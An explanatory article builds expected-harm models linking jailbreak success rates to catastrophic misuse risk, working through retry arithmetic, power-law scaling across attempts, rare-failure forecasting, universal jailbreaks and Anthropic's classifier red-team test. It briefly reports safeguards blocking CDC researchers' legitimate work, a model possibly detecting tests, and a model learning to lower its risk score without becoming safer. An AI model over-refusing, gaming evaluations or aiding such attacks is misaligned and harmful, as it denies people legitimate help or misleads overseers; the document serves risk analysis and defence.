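# Expected-harm models linking jailbreak success rates to catastrophic misuse risk

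## What the models multiply, and what counts as a success

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Testers usually report how well a model resists jailbreaks as an attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that work. Expected-harm models use that percentage as one input to estimate how many additional deaths or dollars of loss misuse of an AI model causes in a year. They also need numbers that a jailbreak test cannot provide, such as how many people try to carry out a real-world attack and how much an AI model's help improves their chances.

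Here, a safeguard is any measure that stops a user from getting harmful help, such as refusal training, account bans, identity checks, and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. A red team is a group of people whom a developer pays or otherwise rewards to find ways past the safeguards without doing real harm.

### An 88% success rate

On 27 July 2026, the technology site The Next Web published a story by Constantin (2026), *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, with a headline citing attack success rates as high as 88%. That figure matches the top of the range that Cisco, the networking company, had reported two months earlier in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). Conley and Chang tested 15 proprietary AI models with 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the tester can rephrase and keep trying after a refusal. Between 7.89% and 88.30% of the attacks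 succeeded, depending on the model.

The 88.30% success rate is for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the rate fell to 43.47%. The 88.30% figure pools requests on many topics and is not a rate for biological weapons. Across the 15 models, the success rate ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, with branded content at 48.00%. Most combinations of model and topic got only five attacks, so their success rates could change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

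The bioweapon finding seems to be separate. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained potentially dangerous answers. It gives no success rate and does not name Grok.

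Conley and Chang warn readers not to take their result as "an absolute ground-truth harm rate". They tested base models without the content filters of a deployed product, and they chose some prompts because those prompts tend to work.

Even if the 88% figure were exactly right for bioweapon questions put to a deployed product, it would describe only attempts. We would still not know how many people make them, how long each person keeps trying, or what any of them manages to do with an answer. Digital Trends reports that hundreds of ChatGPT users began asking about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in the summer of 2025, and that OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges. Some of those users were presumably just curious, and asking a chatbot a question is weak evidence that someone has started to build a weapon.

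Researchers who work on safeguards know that safeguard measurements have not yet been tied to overall risk. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, write that red teaming can already quantify how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks which measurements of a safeguard a developer should take, and which values correspond to a given level of risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, add that developers who never measure the risk cannot know how much their safeguards reduce it.

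Stricter safeguards also block legitimate work. According to Digital Trends, Claude's restrictions reportedly got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. If developers don't know whether halving the jailbreak success rate prevents half the harm or hardly any of it, they may make safeguards too weak, or block legitimate work for little benefit.

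### An answer, usable help, a completed attack

Much of the trouble in getting from a success rate to a risk comes from using one word, "success", for three different events.

Jailbreak tests count harmful answers, but testers do not agree on what a harmful answer is. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none; most of the others used an earlier definition or left it to the scoring software. Wan and colleagues then ran eight common automated evaluators on identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, one evaluator counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%, so the choice of evaluator alone can change p, the attack success rate, by a factor of four. A human annotator put the figure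 at 5.0%. The evaluator with the lower count missed responses that contained fake news or fake reviews. The one with the higher count included 32 responses that a simple check for refusal phrases identified as refusals, mostly of requests for help with bombs or other weapons.

Even the human labels do not show whether an answer would help anyone. For requests about weapons or hacking, Wan and colleagues counted a response as a success if it complied and gave steps, whether or not the steps would work. That rule is reasonable for testing whether a model follows its safeguards, but a risk estimate based on it will count some answers that are useless to an attacker.

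For a risk estimate, p should be the whole rate at which attackers get harmful answers, including those given without a jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful requests to eight open-weight systems twice, once plainly and once inside a known jailbreak. The systems gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the jailbreaks. The paper reports the difference, 7.57 percentage points, as the systems' average "resilience gap". This gap is a sensible measure of what jailbreaking adds, but it leaves out the answers to plain requests, which are just as useful to an attacker.

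An attacker needs answers that are correct, reasonably complete, and about the parts of the project where the attacker was stuck. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that comes closer to measuring this kind of help. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would have to ask. Each member of a red team then tries to get the requests fulfilled, while the developer records how long that takes. Graders score every response from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).

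The access probability, J, is the probability that an attacker gets usable help at some point in a campaign, which is one attacker's whole project from the first query to a completed or abandoned attack. J can be far higher than p, because an attacker who fails can try again. If the n attempts are independent, J = 1 − (1 − p)^n, which the next section explains. J can also be lower than p, if the attacker needs many good answers or if the test counted bad answers as successes. Estimates of J have to come from tests of the product and subject that the attacker would use. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a set of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI on weapons development and offensive hacking, found that the robustness of safeguards varied substantially between providers and between those domains. An average over topics or companies may therefore not describe any safeguard an actual attacker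 would meet.

A completed attack is much rarer than either of these. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises New York Times interviews with biosecurity specialists who test chatbots for AI companies. Several had received detailed responses on obtaining genetic material and modifying pathogens. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask. These attempts were successful by any evaluator's standard, and the responses may also have been usable help. But experts also told the newspaper that a biological attack would still take significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions. Most of the disagreement about misuse risk is over how likely such help is to lead to a completed attack, which no jailbreak test measures.

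Researchers use "attempt" to mean different things. Clymer and colleagues use "misuse attempt" for a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks, while Murray and colleagues use "attempt" for a launched cyberattack. Here, "attempt" always means one try at getting past the safeguards.

### The four factors

In the simplest case the harm that an AI model adds in a year is a product of four numbers:

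Added expected harm = A × J × s × D

"Expected" is a term from probability theory, where an expected value is the sum of the sizes of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Expected harm is the average loss over a great many repetitions of the same year.

- A is the number of attackers, the people or groups who begin a campaign in a year. Estimates of it come from threat intelligence, past cases and expert judgement.
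- J is the access probability. It is the only place where the attack success rate enters, and red teams supply most of the evidence for it.
- s is the uplift, the rise in an attacker's probability of completing the attack that comes from having the model's help. It is a difference between two probabilities and not a ratio: going from 0.1% to 1.1% is an uplift of one percentage point, although the chance has grown elevenfold. Clymer and colleagues would estimate it from dangerous capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do with its safeguards off, together with experts' judgement of how attackers would fare alone. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to translate scores on hacking benchmarks into changes in risk.
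- D is the harm per success, the average damage of one completed attack in deaths or money. Experts on the particular threat estimate it, and a jailbreak test has no bearing on it.

The product is close to the one Murray and colleagues use for cyberattacks: the number of actors, the attacks each launches per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. Here A covers the first two factors by counting campaigns. The success probability splits into J and s to separate the effect of safeguards from the effect of the help itself.

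Baseline risk, the expected harm that would exist if the AI model were not available, does not appear in the formula. The reason takes a line of algebra. Let b be the probability that an attacker completes the attack without the model. An attacker who gets usable help completes it with probability b + s, and one who does not get help is left with b. Averaged over both, the probability is

J(b + s) + (1 − J)b = b + Js

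Multiplying by A and D gives a total expected harm of AbD + AJsD. The first term is the baseline risk, which exists whether or not anyone releases the model. Subtracting it leaves the four-factor product, AJsD. Clymer and colleagues also define a model's contribution as risk with the assistant minus risk without it, but they calculate both risks from the time attackers are willing to spend, which a later section covers.

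Including the baseline would make safeguards look much less effective than they are. If baseline harm is $500 million a year and a model adds $50 million, a safeguard that halves the added harm lowers the total from $550 million to $525 million. That is a fall of less than 5%, even though the safeguard removed half the harm the developer could have prevented.

The subtraction works only if an attacker who fails to get help ends up no worse off than if the AI model had never existed, which ignores any weeks lost to fruitless jailbreaking. It also requires that the model not change A or D, which is more doubtful. In the nine cyberattack scenarios of Murray and colleagues, AI raised the number of attackers, the number of attacks, the probability of success and the damage, and no single factor dominated. If a chatbot's availability leads people to begin campaigns they would never otherwise have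 begun, all of their expected harm is added harm, including the part they could have done without its help, so the simple product is too low.

The formula still makes the disagreement easier to see. According to SFist's summary, companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic respond to the biosecurity testers that the chatbots' outputs reflect publicly available information and do not enable real-world harm, which is a claim about s. If that were right, a model with no safeguards would add almost nothing, and the success rate would hardly matter. The testers are alarmed because they think s is large enough to worry about, and more jailbreak testing cannot settle which side is right.

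### A running example

The sections that follow use one set of inputs: A = 50 attackers a year, s = 1%, and D = $10 billion. These numbers are invented for the arithmetic and estimate nothing. Together they give

50 × J × 0.01 × $10 billion = $5 billion × J

With J = 1%, one attacker every two years gets usable help, and one in a hundred of those attackers completes an attack that would otherwise have failed. This adds 0.005 attacks a year, or one every two centuries. At $10 billion per attack, the added expected harm is $50 million a year.

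Using Cisco's range of success rates as J would give added harm of about $395 million to $4.4 billion a year. These estimates mean very little, because the rates describe attempts, cover mixed topics, and come from models tested without their deployed filters.

Harm is proportional to J in this formula, so cutting J from 1% to 0.5% cuts the added harm from $50 million to $25 million. Developers do not set J directly; a better classifier lowers p, and the effect on J depends on how often each attacker tries. The $50 million is an average over many years, nearly all of which would add no loss, while a very rare one would add $10 billion. If someone posted online a jailbreak that worked on everything, all 50 attackers might get help at once, which would push the expected harm towards $5 billion. The example leaves open when halving p halves the harm and when a single success determines it.

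## Repeated attempts: when halving the success rate halves the risk

Halving p halves the added expected harm only if it also halves J, the access probability. Whether it does depends mainly on n, the number of attempts each attacker makes.

### Equal odds on every attempt

The simplest assumption is that every attempt works with the same probability p, whatever happened on the attempts before it. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An attacker goes without help only if all n fail, so

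J = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, (1 − p)^n is almost equal to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. The product np, written here as x, is the average number of successes an attacker would have if they made all n attempts instead of stopping at the first success. Then J ≈ 1 − e^(−x).

A safeguard that halves p turns x into x/2. The fraction of J that remains is

(1 − e^(−x/2)) / (1 − e^(−x)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/2))

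because 1 − e^(−x) is the product of 1 − e^(−x/2) and 1 + e^(−x/2).

| x = np | J before | J after halving p | Fraction of J that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 51% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 99% |

When x is far below 1, most attackers fail and hardly any would succeed twice, so halving the success rate stops about half of the attackers who would have got help. In this proportional range, the added expected harm also falls by roughly half. An attacker with x = 10 averages ten successes but needs only one. Halving p lowers the average to five, so the attacker still almost always gets the help. This is saturation, where success is already so likely that lowering the success rate changes little.

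In the running example, the added expected harm is $5 billion × J. Suppose p is 0.1%. If each attacker makes 10 attempts, halving p lowers J from 1.0% to 0.5% and the harm from $50 million to $25 million a year. If each makes 3,000 attempts, halving p lowers J only from 95% to 78%, and the harm from about $4.75 billion to $3.9 billion a year. A jailbreak test that measures only p would give the same result in both cases.

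When J is saturated, halving p removes a small fraction of the expected harm, but the amount can still be large. Against the persistent attackers, this prevents about $870 million of expected harm a year, compared with $25 million against the others. Halving p lowers J most at x ≈ 1.4, where J falls from 75% to 50%. The drop is half a percentage point at x = 0.01 and about two-thirds of a point at x = 10. To halve J against attackers who make 3,000 attempts, a developer would have to cut p nearly fivefold, from 0.1% to about 0.021%. At x = 10, the cut would have to be about fourteenfold.

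Risk depends on the success rate p and the number of attempts n only through their product, so an account ban that stops attackers after half as many attempts reduces risk as much as halving p. If attackers double their attempts, they cancel the reduction from halving p.

It is easy to use np as though it were a probability when it is no longer small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They approximate the probability of at least one harmful output a day by np, which equals 1. The exact formula gives 63%; the 1 is the average number of harmful outputs. Their million queries also come from all the model's users together, whereas n in the formula for J counts one attacker's own attempts. (The same curve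 does apply across attackers when the question is whether at least one of them completes an attack, which a later section covers.)

### Requests of unequal difficulty

A jailbreak test averages over many requests, and a model may refuse some of them far more reliably than others. In the extreme case, a model always answers one request in a thousand and always refuses the other 999. Its measured p is 0.1%, as in the running example, but an attacker gains nothing by trying the same request 3,000 times, so J stays at 0.1%. A developer who gets the model to refuse half of the requests it now answers halves J, however large n is.

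Real models fall between this case and equal odds. Suppose a test contains four kinds of request in equal numbers, which succeed on 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of attempts. The average p is about 2.8%. If every request had that p, 1,000 attempts would get an answer to almost any of them. With the mixture, 1,000 attempts per request get an answer to nearly all requests of the two easiest kinds, 63% of the third kind and 10% of the fourth. J averages 68% over the four kinds.

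Halving p for every request lowers J to 61%. If the developer instead halves p only for the easiest kind of request, the average p falls from 2.8% to 1.5%, which would look like a big improvement in a test report, but J after 1,000 attempts stays at 68%. The easy requests account for most of the average, but a persistent attacker succeeds on them anyway, so J for that attacker depends on the hard requests, which barely affect the measured success rate.

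Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in real jailbreak data. They reanalysed attempts that Hughes and colleagues had made in 2024 on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. For each single request, the probability that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with n, as (1 − p)^n does. Averaged over the requests, it fell much more slowly and roughly followed a power law: the failing share, meaning the share of requests on which all n attempts fail, was proportional to n^(−a) for some constant a. (Strictly, the power law was in the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the failing share when that share is small.)

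An average of exponentials can follow a power law because the mix of requests in the failing share changes as attempts accumulate. After n attempts, the attacker has probably succeeded on requests with p well above 1/n and failed on those with p well below it, so the failing share is close to the share of requests with p below about 1/n. If the share of requests with p below a small value q is proportional to q^a, the failing share is proportional to (1/n)^a, which is the power law.

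Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the probability density of p near zero is C × p^(a−1), averaging (1 − p)^n over it gives approximately C × Γ(a) × n^(−a) for large n, where Γ(a) depends only on a. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires a density of this form near zero. The result therefore depends on a heavy tail of very hard requests, which thins out slowly as p approaches zero. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, which is consistent with this explanation. Attackers succeeded on every request within the 10,000 attempts, so no very hard requests remained, and the share of requests still failing fell faster than any power law.

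If p halves for every request, those that used to have p below 2/n now have p below 1/n, so 2^a times as many requests as before fall below 1/n. The failing share, which is proportional to (np)^(−a), also grows by a factor of 2^a. For text requests, Schaeffer and colleagues give values of a between 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.492 for GPT-4o mini, so halving p multiplies the failing share by only 1.2 to 1.4.

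Suppose an attacker fails on 10% of requests, so that J is 90%. Under these power laws, halving p raises the failing share to between 12% and 14%, so J stays at 86% or more. Under equal odds, halving p would raise the failing share to its square root, 32%, and J would fall to 68%. For a given starting J near saturation, unequal difficulty therefore makes halving p reduce J much less. To double the failing share, a developer would have to cut p by a factor of 2^(1/a), about 4 for GPT-4o mini and about 15 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

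These exponents describe 2024 models on one set of requests, and I am wary of treating them as properties of the models. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves suspect that the heavy tail comes partly from benchmark designers wanting a spread of difficulty and partly from researchers' interest in data that show a neat pattern. An attacker with a particular project also does not draw requests at random from HarmBench. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is fixed and finds that it changes as the number of attempts grows.

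Even an approximate power law can help with prediction over a modest range. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, which leads to the same kind of power law. They estimate a from a small test and extend the measured failing share from n attempts to a larger number N:

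failing share at N = failing share at n × (n/N)^a

If half of the requests withstand 100 attempts and a is 0.4, about 20% should withstand 1,000. Using data from 100 attempts per request, this method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. These predictions were for the same requests, and Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values may change with a different set.

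They also found that the ranking of attack methods can reverse with repeated attempts. Of two methods tried on GPT-4.1 mini, one had the lower success rate on the first attempt but the higher one by the fifteenth. Angell and colleagues found that repeated sampling can also change how models compare. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer was 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose only from 0.3% to 17.9%.

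Part of those increases may come from errors by the automated evaluator. If an evaluator wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, then x = 1 over 10,000 responses to each request, and it would mark 63% of requests as successful attacks even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The evaluators that Wan and colleagues compared disagreed on far more than one response in 10,000. A scoring error that barely changes p can therefore account for most of an estimate of J. Angell and colleagues list evaluator errors among the limitations of their work.

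The attempts may also depend on one another, as *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out for repeated responses to one prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that "independent" does not quite describe the jailbreak data they used, because the original researchers ran attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success. They think this matters little for their result, but dependence could matter a good deal in a real campaign. Someone whose p rises as they learn from refusals does better than the formula predicts, while someone who keeps repeating an approach that a classifier always blocks does worse.

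### What a clean test can rule out

Schaeffer and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that measuring p in a test and putting it into the formula gives a biased estimate of J. J rises less and less steeply as p increases, so an underestimate of p lowers J by more than an equally large overestimate raises it, which makes the estimate too low on average. In the worst case, no attempt in the test succeeds, so the measured p is zero and the formula gives J = 0 however many times the attacker tries.

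A clean test does put an upper limit on p. Suppose m independent trials all fail. The largest p that we cannot reject at 95% confidence is the one for which so long a run of failures would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/m. The true p may be far below this limit, or even zero, and the test cannot distinguish between these cases.

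A clean test is fairly reassuring about attackers who make few attempts, but offers almost no reassurance about those who try as often as the testers did. After 3,000 clean trials, p could still be 0.1%. For attackers who make 10 attempts, J is then at most about 1%, and the added harm in the running example is at most about $50 million a year. For attackers who make 3,000 attempts, x could be as high as 3, J as high as 95%, and the added harm as high as $4.75 billion a year. J reaches 95% because 0.1% is the p at which 3,000 failures in a row have a 5% chance, so 3,000 attempts at that p have a 95% chance of at least one success.

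A developer who wants to show that J is at most 5% needs about 58 trials with no successful jailbreak for every attempt the attacker can make. For 3,000 attempts, that is about 175,000 trials, and showing that J is at most 1% would take nearly 900,000. An automated test could conceivably run that many, but these totals are far beyond what human red-teamers can do. The bound still holds if requests vary in difficulty, because J is then lower on average than the average p would suggest. It fails if the attacker's requests are easier to get through than the test's.

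*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) contains a more general theorem. For any limit on the number of roughly independent trials, there is a harm rate below which finding zero harmful answers cannot be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers makes p larger, possibly large enough for the test to detect. But borderline answers may be of little use to an attacker, in which case the test would measure a different event from the one that matters for J. More trials also help less if the model detects that it is being tested and follows one policy throughout, because every trial then gives information about the same policy.

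Angell and colleagues partly overcome this limit with importance sampling, which deliberately makes failures more common. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more readily, and collect responses from the copy. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. With 500 responses they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many responses for the same accuracy. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer could use it on its own model, but outside testers could not use it on a proprietary model. It also gives no direct information about p for requests that nobody thought to include in the test.

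### Forecasting failures too rare to test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast those missing requests from the pattern in the ones they have. A pass-or-fail test discards information about how close each query came to succeeding, so they instead estimate each query's "elicitation probability", which is p, the probability that one response to that query shows the harmful behaviour. This probability can be tiny but still measurable when an ordinary test would record a failure.

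If an attacker's n queries have different probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

which reduces to the formula for J when they are all equal. Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The forecast therefore concerns how high the highest one will be among, say, 100,000 queries, given a test of only 1,000.

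The method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, once the score is high enough, the logarithm of the share of queries above it falls almost linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

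Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 at least 10^(−4). Moving to queries ten times rarer multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. If the score follows a straight line, each further factor of ten multiplies the exponent by two-thirds again. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%. A developer could conclude from 1,000 failed queries that a much larger deployment would contain some that succeed more than 1% of the time.

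Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly with Claude models. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they lead developers to think a model is safer than it is.

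A tenfold error in p can be tolerable or serious, depending on x. In the running example with 10 attempts, estimating p at 0.1% when it is really 1% puts expected harm at $50 million a year instead of nearly $480 million. With 3,000 attempts, the same error puts J at 95% instead of almost 100%.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of any useful answer, because the first takes much less computation. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts in that test were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

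Two later papers tested forecasts of this kind, with different results. Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the test was easy because the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first and, since the split was random, rewordings of the same request would usually have landed in both.

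Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts that had been flagged as toxic and scored each model by the probability that its reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). The error may be a different size for jailbreaks, because an offensive first word is very different from usable help with a weapon, and these were open models. But Schwarzer and Niekum's explanations for the error seem likely to apply to jailbreaks too.

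Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast's error to several sources. Random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low, because the forecast extends a line fitted to the top test scores, and the true curve may bend beyond them. A rare kind of input that is missing from the test always makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in a hundred million gets a model to comply, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. When scores on common prompts carry little information about the rare kind, no method can predict it from common prompts alone.

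To fix this, they train the model itself so that its worst scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 in two artificial settings, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt. I think these assumptions are the most serious limitation for misuse. Attackers deliberately search for the rare inputs that work, and one who finds such an input can reuse it on every later attempt. For that attacker, p may be close to 1, even though the average over everyone's queries has hardly changed.

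## Attacks that need many answers from the model

The formula J = 1 − (1 − p)^n treats usable help as a single thing that an attacker either gets or does not. A long technical project would probably raise many different questions, and an attacker who got an answer to only one would still need the others. In that case, J is the probability of getting every answer the campaign needs, and a change in the success rate affects it very differently.

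### Getting each answer separately

Suppose a campaign needs k answers and the attacker makes one attempt at each. Let q be the probability that such an attempt works. (It is the attack success rate for the questions this attacker has to ask, which may be easier or harder than the ones in a test.) If the attempts are independent,

J = q^k

Halving q multiplies J by (1/2)^k, which is 1/1,024 for ten answers. About one campaign in a thousand gets all ten answers when q is 50%, compared with about one in a million when q is 25%.

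Few attackers would give up after one refusal. If they make up to r attempts at each answer, they get any given answer with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r, so

J = (1 − (1 − q)^r)^k

With ten answers and five attempts at each, halving q from 50% to 25% lowers J from 73% to 7%. In the running example, the added expected harm falls from about $3.6 billion to $330 million a year. This elevenfold drop is much more than twofold but much less than a thousandfold. With 20 attempts at each answer, the same halving of q lowers J only from almost 100% to 97%.

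When q is small, the result again depends on an average number of successes, here x = qr for each answer. Halving q multiplies J by some fraction f when the attack needs one answer, and by f^k when it needs k answers.

| x = qr | J for one answer, before and after halving q | J for ten answers, before and after halving q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% → 39% | 1.0% → 0.009% |
| 3 | 95% → 78% | 60% → 8% |
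| 10 | almost 100% → 99.3% | almost 100% → 93% |

For a campaign that needs ten answers, halving q halves J only near x = 5.3, where J drops from 95% to 47%. Attackers who make fewer attempts than that lose much more than half of their access, and attackers who make many more lose little.

The number of attempts needed per answer grows much more slowly than the number of answers. To have an even chance of getting every answer, an attacker needs x of about 0.7 for one answer, 2.7 for ten and 4.3 for fifty. Going from one answer to fifty therefore takes about six times as many attempts per answer, or about 300 times as many in total.

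But retrying only helps an attacker who can tell that an answer is bad. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers* that non-experts usually cannot check scientific claims. A non-expert can recognise a refusal and try again, but may accept a confident wrong answer. If each answer the attacker accepts is correct with probability c, J can be no higher than c^k, however many refusals the attacker gets past. If c is 90% and the attacker needs ten answers, J is at most 35%.

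For the same average q, J is also lower when some of the needed answers are harder to get than others. If nine answers have a q of 95% and the tenth has a q of 5%, the average is 86%. Ten answers at 86% each would give a J of 22%, but the true J is 3% because the attacker needs the hard answer too. A developer who reliably blocks one indispensable answer stops the campaign, unless the attacker can find that answer elsewhere.

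### One technique for every answer

With a universal jailbreak, success on one answer is no longer independent of success on the others. In the simplest version, the jailbreak has probability u of working for all the answers and otherwise works for none. Then J = u for any k, so halving u only halves J.

Two models can have the same measured success rate and very different values of J. Suppose attempts on each of ten questions succeed 10% of the time. If the successes are independent, J without retries is one in ten billion, and the added expected harm in the running example is 50 cents a year. If the successes all come from the one attacker in ten who has a universal jailbreak, J is 10% and the harm is $500 million a year. A test report that gives only the average success rate does not distinguish between these cases. Readers also need to know how many of the questions a single technique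 or attacker got answered.

Attackers may also have both routes open to them:

J = u + (1 − u) × q^k

With u at 1%, q at 50% and k at 10, J is about 1.1%. Halving q removes less than a tenth of that, while halving u removes almost half. Once a developer has made it hard to collect answers one at a time, nearly all the remaining risk in a long campaign comes from universal jailbreaks. (They can also spread from one attacker to others, which is a separate problem that a later section covers.)

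Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic chose to defend against universal jailbreaks for essentially this reason. They argue that a non-expert gets significant uplift only from answers that are reliably accurate, detailed, and available for the vast majority of the questions the project raises. A universal jailbreak provides all of this. Their defence, constitutional classifiers, consists of AI models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains these classifiers on synthetic examples, which a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

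Their red-team test measured breadth directly by requiring participants to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The bounty, up to $15,000, rose with the number of questions answered in a report. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even when graders required only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and nine contained answers to more than six. When graders required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five. The questions also differed a lot in difficulty. At the half-detail standard, only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

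### Anthropic's fifty-step calculation

In Appendix C, Sharma and colleagues use this test to estimate how much the classifiers reduce uplift. They imagine a scientific process of N independent steps, all of which have to succeed. An attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step after an answer as detailed as the unguarded model's, a 50% chance after one with half the detail, and a 5% chance otherwise.

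The chances of getting those answers come from the most successful red-teamer, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all of their reports combined. The calculation therefore gives an attacker a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half the detail. (These add up to 100%, so the 5% figure never enters the comparison.) The average probability of completing a step behind the classifiers is

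0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Without safeguards it is 0.95. Over 50 steps, the ratio between the two is

(0.77 / 0.95)^50 ≈ 0.000027

or about 3 in 100,000. An attacker's chance of completing the process falls from 7.7% to about 2 in a million. These probabilities combine J and s, since they cover both getting the answers and succeeding with them.

The paper claims a median reduction of five orders of magnitude. The ratio above is a 36,000-fold reduction, or 4.6 orders, which matches the claim to the nearest order. The safeguards look somewhat better by the median than by the mean. A typical attacker, who gets full detail on exactly 30 of the 50 steps, has a 380,000-fold lower chance of success than one using the unguarded model. Expected harm depends on the mean, which the luckier attackers raise.

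Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and list several of its simplifications. The reduction is extremely sensitive to them, including the choice of 50 steps. With the same inputs, the risk falls by a factor of eight for a 10-step process and by a factor of more than a billion for a 100-step process.

The assumption that the attacker gets only one chance per step matters about as much. The authors concede that non-experts could probably recover from some errors by asking further questions. The table gives the probability of completing all 50 steps when the attacker can try each one more than once. In the third column, the attacker gets a new answer before every try, with the same 60/40 chances. In the last column, an attacker who got half the detail has to use that same answer for every try.

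| Tries per step | No safeguards | Classifiers, new answer each try | Classifiers, same answer each try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 99% | 54% | 7.7% |

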